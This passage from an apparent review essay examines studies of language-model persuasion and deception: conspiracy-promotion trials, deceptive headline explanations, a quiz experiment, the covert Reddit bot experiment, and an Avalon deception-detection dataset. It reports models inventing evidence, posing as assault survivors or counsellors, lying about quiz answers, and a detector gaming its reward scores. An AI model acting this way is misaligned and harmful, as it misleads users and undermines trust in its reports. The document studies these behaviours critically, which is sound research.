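Testing persuaders on language models is cheap, but language models may not respond to persuasion as people do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. GPT-5 debated claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with people who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. GPT-5 had no separate record of the listener's beliefs, yet it changed people's minds more than control conversations about unrelated topics did. This held in both writing and speech, and for personal decisions such as whether to leave a job.

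Of 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped by pattern, 44 hardly changed their beliefs. The other 40 shifted about eleven times as far on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back. Messages that relied more on authority were associated with smaller shifts, although the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

They then built an artificial listener with an explicit set of beliefs. It is a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each belief and the connections between them. Someone who becomes more convinced that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, should also become more convinced that social media are making people stupid. The networks had three or four such supporting beliefs on average. Each message changes the listener in three stages:

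1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It notes which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction, and how far it appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
2. A fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The size of the change depends on how relevant the claim is and how susceptible this listener is to that kind of appeal.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

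The researchers compared this listener with an ordinary language model playing the part and with a language model that had a description of the network in its instructions. Another language model rated how human each conversation seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian listener scored 81, real people 80, the ordinary model 65 and the model with the description 64. Describing a set of beliefs to a language model was evidently not enough to make it update them as a person would.

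A "naive" persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. It changed both language-model listeners' agreement more than GPT-5 did, but changed the Bayesian listener's less. In one debate about internet censorship, the ordinary model's agreement stayed at about 3% with GPT-5 as the persuader. It rose to 92% when the naive persuader repeated that the claim was false, which should have lowered it.

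When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the naive one came first or second with the language-model listeners and last with the Bayesian listener. This casts doubt on results from simulated listeners, including those of Ju and colleagues. A developer who trained a persuader on language-model listeners could end up rewarding mindless repetition.

The evidence that the Bayesian listener resembles people is still thin. A language model judged how human it seemed, and the researchers did not test the naive persuader on people. They also tested how well each simulation predicted the final beliefs of particular people who had started from similar positions. The Bayesian listener had an average error of 0.143, against 0.145 for both of the others, a difference too small to choose between them.

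In this study the listener had the explicit beliefs, and the persuader could not see them. A persuader could use the same kind of network to test several messages on a simulated listener and send the one that persuaded it most. This would be Donald's method with probabilities instead of fixed rules, and it would work only as well as the simulation matched the person. Moore and colleagues warn that accurate simulated listeners could help people manipulate others more effectively, and recommend human oversight and testing for deception wherever developers use them to train persuaders.

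## Language models told to argue for falsehoods

Simulated listeners can mislead researchers about what persuades people, so the best evidence on whether language models can spread false beliefs comes from trials on people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 American adults. The paper first appeared in January 2026 as "Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies."

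### Arguing for and against a conspiracy

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to talk with a model told to argue that the theory was true ("bunking") or one told to argue that it was false. In three of the four experiments, both sets of instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The conversation opened with the participant's description of the theory and typically lasted five to ten minutes. The participant then rated their belief again.

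One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and backed the theory with made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the ordinary version, and the third told the ordinary version to use only truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models from four companies. The table leaves out one of these, GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow its instructions. An AI system with web access checked the models' claims.

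| Model | Belief change when it argued for the theory | Belief change when it argued against | How often it argued for the theory when told to | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
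| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracies about as much as it lowered it. Its safeguards made no visible difference, because the ordinary version argued for conspiracies as often as the version without safeguards.

The experiments had no control group, since earlier research had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about something else. The claim that the two effects are equal depends on that finding holding here too. If ratings drifted up by two points whatever the conversation was about, the true effects in the first experiment would be about 11.6 points for the theory and 14.1 against it. But the same drift in both groups could not explain the gap of nearly 26 points between them.

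The averages also don't show how far individuals moved. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a conspiracy more often produced a small shift, as though people had concluded that the theory might have some truth to it.

Telling more lies did not obviously make a model more persuasive. Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice Claude's, but Gemini raised belief by less. The comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways.

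When told to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in about 16%. Among the people it was told to convince, belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. A capable model can therefore have safeguards that prevent this kind of misuse, but the other three companies' models lacked effective ones.

### Telling the model to stick to the truth

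Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model not following instructions. In about 15% of conversations, it did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up making the opposite case. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

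The paper's own figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If *c* is the average rise in belief when the model did argue for the theory, then

0.852*c* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

so *c* is about 7.8. The ordinary model had raised belief by 11.9 points. About 4.1 points of the reduction therefore came from less persuasive arguments, and about 3.3 from conversations in which the model did not make the case.

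The two experiments compared here had separately recruited participants, and those in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average. But the effect of arguing against conspiracies was nearly the same in both, so the age difference is unlikely to be the main explanation.

A model restricted to the truth could still mislead people. Fact-checking found 91% of the participants' theories to be false, yet the model's truthful arguments for them raised belief. It did this by paltering, for example by emphasising suspicious facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Checking each statement separately would miss this kind of deception. Even in the first two experiments, most of the model's claims for conspiracies were accurate, and belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

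### Corrections and what people would post

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then learned that the AI might have lied, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the earlier false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails ended at 10%.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the harm, since people ended up believing their theory less than they had originally. But their belief fell less overall than that of people who had heard only the case against their theory, who ended up 12.1 points below their starting point. This comparison is rough because the two groups' final conversations had different purposes. The conditions for the correction were also unusually favourable. It came immediately, addressed the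 exact claims the person had heard, and began only after participants confirmed they understood that they had probably been exposed to false claims. Some may have lowered their ratings to show that they had understood.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published anything. Claude, Gemini and Grok changed private belief by about 20 points on average in each direction, but their effects on posting differed widely.

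Across all four models, arguing against a theory reduced the share of people who would publicly support it by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would publicly oppose it by 22.2 points. When the models argued for a theory, the share who would support it rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and each of these increases could have been due to chance.

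The paper also reports a 28-fold difference in the effect on posting. This figure is misleading as a measure of how people respond, because it includes the many conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When the models did as they were told, arguing against conspiracy theories had about three times as much effect as arguing for them.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people can come to believe something without wanting to post it because they are more careful in public, where sharing something false can damage their reputation. One result that supports this is that the difference in posting was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the model argued. Someone who hears good objections to a theory may still half believe it but decide not to defend it in front of friends. Hearing arguments in its favour does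 not remove the risk of looking foolish.

### Deceptive explanations of headlines

In a conversation, the effect of a model's reasons is hard to separate from that of its tone or persistence. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations without any conversation. In the study, 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, and people could change their ratings. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation. About half of the labels were wrong.

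GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because." The researchers then selected and checked them. Under a mentalist definition of deception, the researchers were therefore the deceivers and GPT-3 was their tool.

One false headline stated that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza." The deceptive explanation was that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign. Even a real tour would not have shown that the headline was true.

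Calling a false headline true without explanation raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did. This is good evidence that giving a reason makes a falsehood more convincing, because the researchers chose at random who saw explanations.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed people's ratings more, but this does not follow. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. If people's first impressions were right more often than not, deceptive explanations had more room to change them. A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive explanations of headlines that people had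 first rated 3.

The researchers also compared logically valid explanations, which would establish the verdict if true, with invalid ones. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones. For true headlines, they found no significant difference, which suggests that people don't reliably reject bad arguments.

The lying machine had more success with invalid arguments, but it selected fallacies that people tend to miss, whereas GPT-3's invalid explanations just happened not to support the verdict. An argument's persuasiveness probably depends more on whether it seems valid than on whether it is valid.

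Sorting honest explanations from deceptive ones is not easy either. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also included trivia. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its example of a deceptive explanation says that black boxes are bright orange, which they are.

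### Claude against paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and could earn money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with Claude or with a person who could earn money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

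| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 points, nearly twice as much as the paid persuaders' deception did.

Claude's honest advice eliminated a larger share of people's mistakes than its deception did of their correct answers. Deception changed accuracy by more percentage points, lowering it by 15.1 while honest advice raised it by 12.2, but people working alone got only about 30% of questions wrong, so there was less room for improvement. Honest advice eliminated about 41% of those mistakes (12.2/29.8), while deception eliminated about 22% of the correct answers (15.1/70.2). This difference is plausible for a quiz, because people already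 know some of the answers, and a correct answer may sound familiar once someone explains it.

The published conversations include lies by both human and AI persuaders. One question was whether the *Beagle* was the ship on which Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage. A human persuader replied that Darwin had sailed on "the terrier," named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude told another quiz taker that the ship was HMS *Endeavour*, and claimed to remember studying this in a history of science class. Claude's instructions gave it the correct answer and told it to argue against that answer, so its reply was much closer to an ordinary lie than to bullshit, unlike Cicero's remark about a girlfriend.

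Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. People became less likely to follow it when it argued for wrong answers, but not when it argued for right ones. After confidently rejecting one of Claude's wrong answers, people followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop when the wrong answer they rejected came from a human persuader. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude, even though they were not certain whether it was an AI. To keep its influence, a deceiver may therefore need to be honest much of the time.

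The researchers repeated the quiz with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. It misled people more often than the human persuaders in the first experiment had, but was not significantly better than they were at arguing for right answers.

### Confident wording or more facts?

Liu and colleagues looked for features of the messages that could explain Claude's success. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote 14. When the researchers considered several features together, length no longer had a clear effect, but words such as "completely" and "totally" did. Claude used more of these words, and people more often followed the advice of persuaders who used them. The researchers treat this result cautiously because they counted the words but did not vary them experimentally.

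Two larger projects suggest that the number of facts matters more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned the models different persuasive strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

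Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people, including professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes, but the models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models replied almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words.

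The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the AI's behaviour themselves. But they changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, and long, fast messages may also work by leaving people less time to think of objections. Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's advantage here, because the models used fewer words like "completely" than people did.

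More facts did not clearly help persuaders in MindGames, however, where some of the facts made the listener prefer another option.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The 2025 political study instructed models to persuade people, usually without telling them to lie. Even so, more persuasive models and strategies tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. It was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

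The false claims may not be what persuaded people. A model that tries to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to provide facts. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, inaccurate claims did not make a model more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

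Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up. People therefore seem to respond to what looks like evidence, and few can check it during a conversation. This would explain why models arguing for and against conspiracies had such similar effects on belief.

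Models can also be inaccurate when told to be truthful. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in three countries. In all three, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. Commentators quoted in Nature Asia (2025) point out that this happened despite explicit instructions to stick to the truth. These falsehoods were presumably errors rather than lies, but voters were misinformed either way.

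### Does it help to know the listener?

The 2025 political study is also the largest test of personalisation. Some models received the listener's initial opinion and reasons for it. Researchers trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation made the models only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive, and no method added more than one point.

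A smaller study seems to show a much larger benefit, but it compared an AI that had personal information with a human who did not, so it cannot show how much the information contributed. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Salvi and colleagues ran an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 with personal information succeeded 64.4% of the time. Its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human without the information. These figures appear to be the same result, since odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are about 1.81 to 1.

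Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the reader, appeals written for a different sort of person, and generic appeals. The tailored appeals beat the generic ones in one of two experiments, while the mismatched appeals consistently did worst. A persuader with a poor model of its audience might therefore do better with a generic appeal.

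These results count against the idea that language models persuade mainly by tailoring arguments to a profile, but leave open whether models benefit from responding to what people say. In the 2025 study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Conversations let a model answer objections, but they also let it provide many more facts, so it is hard to know which made them more persuasive.

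The conspiracy experiments have the same problem. Every language model began with the participant's own account of the theory and of their doubts, and no comparison group received arguments written for someone else. As with the lying machine, researchers would need such a group to show whether a model of the listener mattered.

### Willing participants and short conversations

All of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part in research. The consent form for the conspiracy experiments warned that information might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. This may have made them more careful than people would be elsewhere. But paid participants also have a reason to read long messages that many people would ignore, so it is unclear whether the experiments overestimate or underestimate how persuasive the models would be outside a study.

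The conspiracy experiments also included only people who were undecided about a theory, so they do not show whether a model could persuade someone who firmly rejected it or strengthen the views of someone who already believed it. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

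The experiments also don't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them straight away, as they were ethically obliged to do. Studies of political opinions offer a rough comparison. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may therefore have little lasting influence, but people who use a chatbot every day could hear the same falsehood many times.

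## The covert persuasion experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich had language models argue with people who, unlike the participants in those trials, had not agreed to take part in research. The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users. Users post an opinion that they accept may be flawed and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even in part, the poster can award it a "delta." The forum bans undisclosed use of AI.

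According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a study of the bots' comments, the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply, and told users about the experiment on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

Counts of the comments differ. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, while the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed contains 1,532 comments. The researchers' unsigned draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts that the bots answered. Ho's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their comments from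 everyone else. The researchers kept using the other 13 accounts.

### How the system produced a reply

The experiment had three arms. The generic and personalised arms used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the generic arm, the models received only the post. In the personalised arm, they also received a profile of the person who wrote it. The "community aligned" arm used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas.

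The draft describes these steps:

1. A language model screened out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. Software assigned each remaining post to an arm at random, balancing the arms by topic and by how hard the posts were to read.
3. In the personalised arm, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
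4. The models for that arm wrote 16 possible replies.
5. Another language model compared the replies in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

The draft adds that a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the third step. The model had to use clues in the person's writing to choose from fixed options, such as age bands. A mention of retirement might indicate age, and regional slang or a local sports team might indicate location. The instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

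In many of the replies, the accounts made up an identity or personal experience. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The Decoder also reports one that claimed to be a former surrogate mother and argued against banning paid surrogacy. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments and found a first-person claim to some identity or experience in 42.9% of them. The archive does not show which arm of the experiment each comment came from, so we cannot tell whether the personalised arm used such claims more than the others did.

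### Why the persuasion rates are weak evidence

| Who wrote the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic arm | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised arm | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned arm | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| People on the forum | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The draft concludes that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. But a poster can award a delta for a very small change of mind. In the draft's illustration of how the forum works, a poster awards one for "factors that I previously ignored," without saying that the original opinion was wrong. Nobody asked posters how strongly they held their opinions before and after, or checked whether they still felt differently a week later. The posters had also come to the forum to hear the other side, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people. Each also chose whether to answer or reward a comment.

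The researchers then excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) that had since been deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the bots look too successful. Assuming the three arms were about equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas, a combined rate of 14.6%. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate for all 1,061 would be 6.6%. That is still more than double the human figure, but a fair comparison would also have to count people's comments on deleted posts.

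A bigger problem with the comparison with people is that the researchers randomised posts among the bots but not between bots and people. The human figure covers direct replies from the whole forum, including careless ones, whereas each bot comment had been chosen over 15 others. The draft also compares the bots with individuals who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. The personalised arm did better than 99% of them, and better than 98% of those who had previously earned at least 30 deltas. This comparison is more demanding, but those people chose which posts to answer, and they answered different posts from the bots.

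Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, points out that the bots could make up whatever personal experience suited the argument, so the results may show that debaters who invent stories, human or machine, beat those who don't. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not control for trolls or other bots, so some of the persuaded posters may not have been people.

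The draft is a short summary that describes the experiment as "still ongoing," and the researchers later decided not to publish a full paper. Outsiders don't know which arm each comment came from, so they cannot recalculate the rates.

The comparison between the generic and personalised arms is more trustworthy because it was randomised and both arms used the same models. Knowing the poster's traits raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. With arms of equal size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +10 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The small gain is consistent with the 2025 study of political persuasion, in which personalisation also added very little.

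This kind of profile is also a poor substitute for theory of mind. It records that someone is probably a conservative man in his forties, but not what he believes about the subject or why. Posters usually explained this in their posts, which the models in every arm of the experiment could read.

### Who deceived whom

The experiment involved several deceptions at once, and the researchers and the models did not contribute equally to each.

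The most basic one concerned who was speaking. The researchers intended this, since they told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They didn't need to state that the accounts were human, because users will assume so on a forum that bans undisclosed AI. The models did not control whether anything was disclosed.

According to the draft, users never suspected AI, which suggests that networks of such bots could blend into online communities. But Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said it had detected many of the fake accounts, according to Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects*. The bots evidently fooled readers more easily than they fooled Reddit, which may have noticed the accounts' behavior rather than their writing.

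Responsibility for the invented life stories is harder to divide. Willison quotes a planned prompt that allowed any strategy "except for deception and lying about facts and real events" but then allowed the model to make up a persona and past experiences. These instructions conflict, because people offer their experiences as evidence of facts. One account described a Hispanic wife whose relatives had never voted Republican but almost all favoured strict immigration control. The family was invented, but a reader who believed the story might reasonably become more confident that many immigrants think this way.

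The researchers permitted such stories in advance and, by their own account, reviewed each one before it appeared, so they intended the deception even though they did not write it. A model decided to use a particular story and filled in the details. Clark and Bringsjord would regard the model as the researchers' instrument. Ward and colleagues' functional definition depends on whether the model told the story *because* of its effect on the reader. The researchers could have tested this by telling the model that the reader knew it was an AI, but the draft reports no such test. A claim to have survived an assault would carry no authority with that reader, so a model that had used the claim to gain authority should leave it out.

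The researchers hid the *profiling* rather than making a false statement about it. A poster would have assumed that a reply responded to the post, not to a guess about the poster's ethnicity. Here only the researchers intended to deceive. The model that compiled the profiles is an especially unlikely deceiver, because the researchers told it that the users had agreed. If it believed anything, it was in the position of the car seller whose mechanic had wrongly assured her that the brakes were sound. The researchers presumably included the false assurance to keep the model from refusing, since they also told it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

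The arguments themselves need not have been deceptive. Posters had asked for counterarguments, and the forum requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. The models argued against whatever the poster believed, apparently without regard for which side was right, which is close to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. But human debaters do the same, and readers of a debating forum can allow for it. A false claim about the evidence, however, would be deceptive. Jaidka and Ahmed found that about three-quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, but they were studying rhetoric and did not assess whether the claims were accurate.

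### The defence and the replies to it

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were in an experiment. In messages that Ho quotes, the researchers said that such studies cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors." They also said that users of this forum ask to hear opposing arguments, that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project, and that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible among the forum's 7,000.

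The moderators replied that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This is only a partial answer, because a downloaded copy cannot show whether a real poster would change their mind, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

A later experiment showed that covert persuasion can be studied without sending bots into a community that forbids them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One of these quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

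However, Kalla's participants did not know that the chatbot they were using was trying to persuade them, whereas the Reddit users knew that commenters were trying to persuade them but not that some were machines. So Kalla's small effect does not show that the Reddit bots were ineffective, though it is evidence against treating their success as typical of covert persuasion.

The claim of ethical approval was weaker than it sounded. According to the university's statement to 404 Media, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow the rules. The moderators said that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised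 ones without consulting it again.

Human review was also a weak safeguard. Reviewers did not stop a bot from posing as a rape survivor, and The Decoder reports that one bot argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

Research ethicists mostly objected to the lack of consent and the damage to the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating bots, and whether the forum could work without that trust. Losing that trust harms even users who never read a bot's comment, so the objection holds even though the bots posted few comments.

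Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception in research can be justified when the research has high social value, but stressed informed consent and the need to involve communities in planning. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, attacked the claim that the study had social value. "Bad science is bad ethics," he said in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. His argument is strong here because the researchers' defence depended on learning something important, and their design left the main comparison with people in doubt.

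### What followed

The university had issued the lead researcher a formal warning before the moderators went public. At first it defended publication, telling the moderators that the project yielded "important insights" and that the risks were minimal. Lee then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. They apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

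The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students was involved while it was running. It said the researchers were therefore responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but, given the university's account, had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. She had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case. As of December 2026, there appears to have been no court ruling, and the university does not appear to have published the result of its own inquiry.

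The clearest change in research policy came from the university's ethics committee, which said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Reddit promised to get better at detecting fake accounts. As of November 2026, Reddit asked users to prove they were human only when it already suspected a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). The 13 accounts that escaped the shadow bans might never have faced that check.

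## Whether building deceivers helps to catch them

The researchers behind the Reddit bots said that people needed to know what bad actors could do. Those who build deceptive agents in the laboratory often argue, similarly, that nobody can detect deception without understanding how it works. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use theory of mind to make this argument in *AVCORP*. A deceiver models what its target believes, they say, so an investigator has to model how the deceiver is modelling them.

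That argument shows a need for a theory of deception, and perhaps for examples of it, which recordings of people lying might supply. It justifies building an artificial deceiver only if the defence would be worse without one.

### A script with two traitors

AVCORP is a collection of 250 games of Avalon, a game in which secret traitors sabotage missions. Ellawela explains that Avalon suits research on detection because the researchers know who the traitors are, so they can measure exactly how often a detector is right. Saad and colleagues simplified the game to two traitors and three loyal players, one of whom is the investigator and speaks last in each round.

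The collection has 5,000 statements. The investigator made 1,000 of them, and each of the other 4,000 has one of 37 labels for the speaker's tactic. For example, "truthful misdirection" means giving accurate details that distract from the relevant truth, a kind of paltering. "Bullshitting" is close to Frankfurt's sense of the word, and "hard lying" means asserting the opposite of what the speaker knows to be true. Traitors made 1,610 statements using tactics reserved for them, and only 122 of these are classed as asserting something known to be false.

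In the first round of game 60, a two-person mission fails. A loyal player accuses one of the traitors and gives reasons. The accused traitor deflects, another loyal player sounds unsure, and the second traitor changes the subject by boasting about how well they would lead the next mission. The investigator then writes notes on all four:

1. It explains each player's behaviour twice, first supposing that the player is loyal and then supposing that the player is a traitor.
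2. It rates its suspicion of each player on a five-step scale from minimal to extreme.
3. It records what each player seems to believe. For strong suspects, it adds what the player wants others to believe, and why.
4. It makes a statement to the group and names the players it thinks are traitors.

Here it strongly suspects the accused traitor, and infers that this player expects the ambiguity to delay an accusation.

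Software fixed the roles, teams, votes and mission results of these games in advance. Each player then received a tactic and a level of skill, and a language model with access to the two traitors' identities wrote lines to match. The games are closer to scripts than to records of deception, because no player was trying to win and no traitor chose a lie for its effect on the investigator.

GPT-5.4 wrote the investigator's notes without being told the roles, and its final notes correctly named both traitors in 233 of the 250 games. Saad and colleagues credit the dialogue, because the mission results alone left more than one possible pair of traitors in 238 games, and guessing among the remaining pairs would have been right only 29% of the time. But the votes and teams also held clues, since the rules that generated them depended on the players' roles. To find out how much the dialogue contributed,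 the researchers would have had to give GPT-5.4 the votes and teams without the dialogue.

### Training a small detector

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 225 of the games and kept 25 for testing. The model first learned to imitate the investigator's notes. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote 16 versions of its notes for each situation and received a score for each.

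The choice of scores mattered. Under the first scheme, the model could get full marks on some scores without identifying the traitors, and one version of the detector named about three suspects per round, although there were always two traitors. The researchers then rewarded the model for classifying players correctly and for suspecting traitors more than loyal players. The best detector, which also learned to label each player's tactic, named about two suspects per round.

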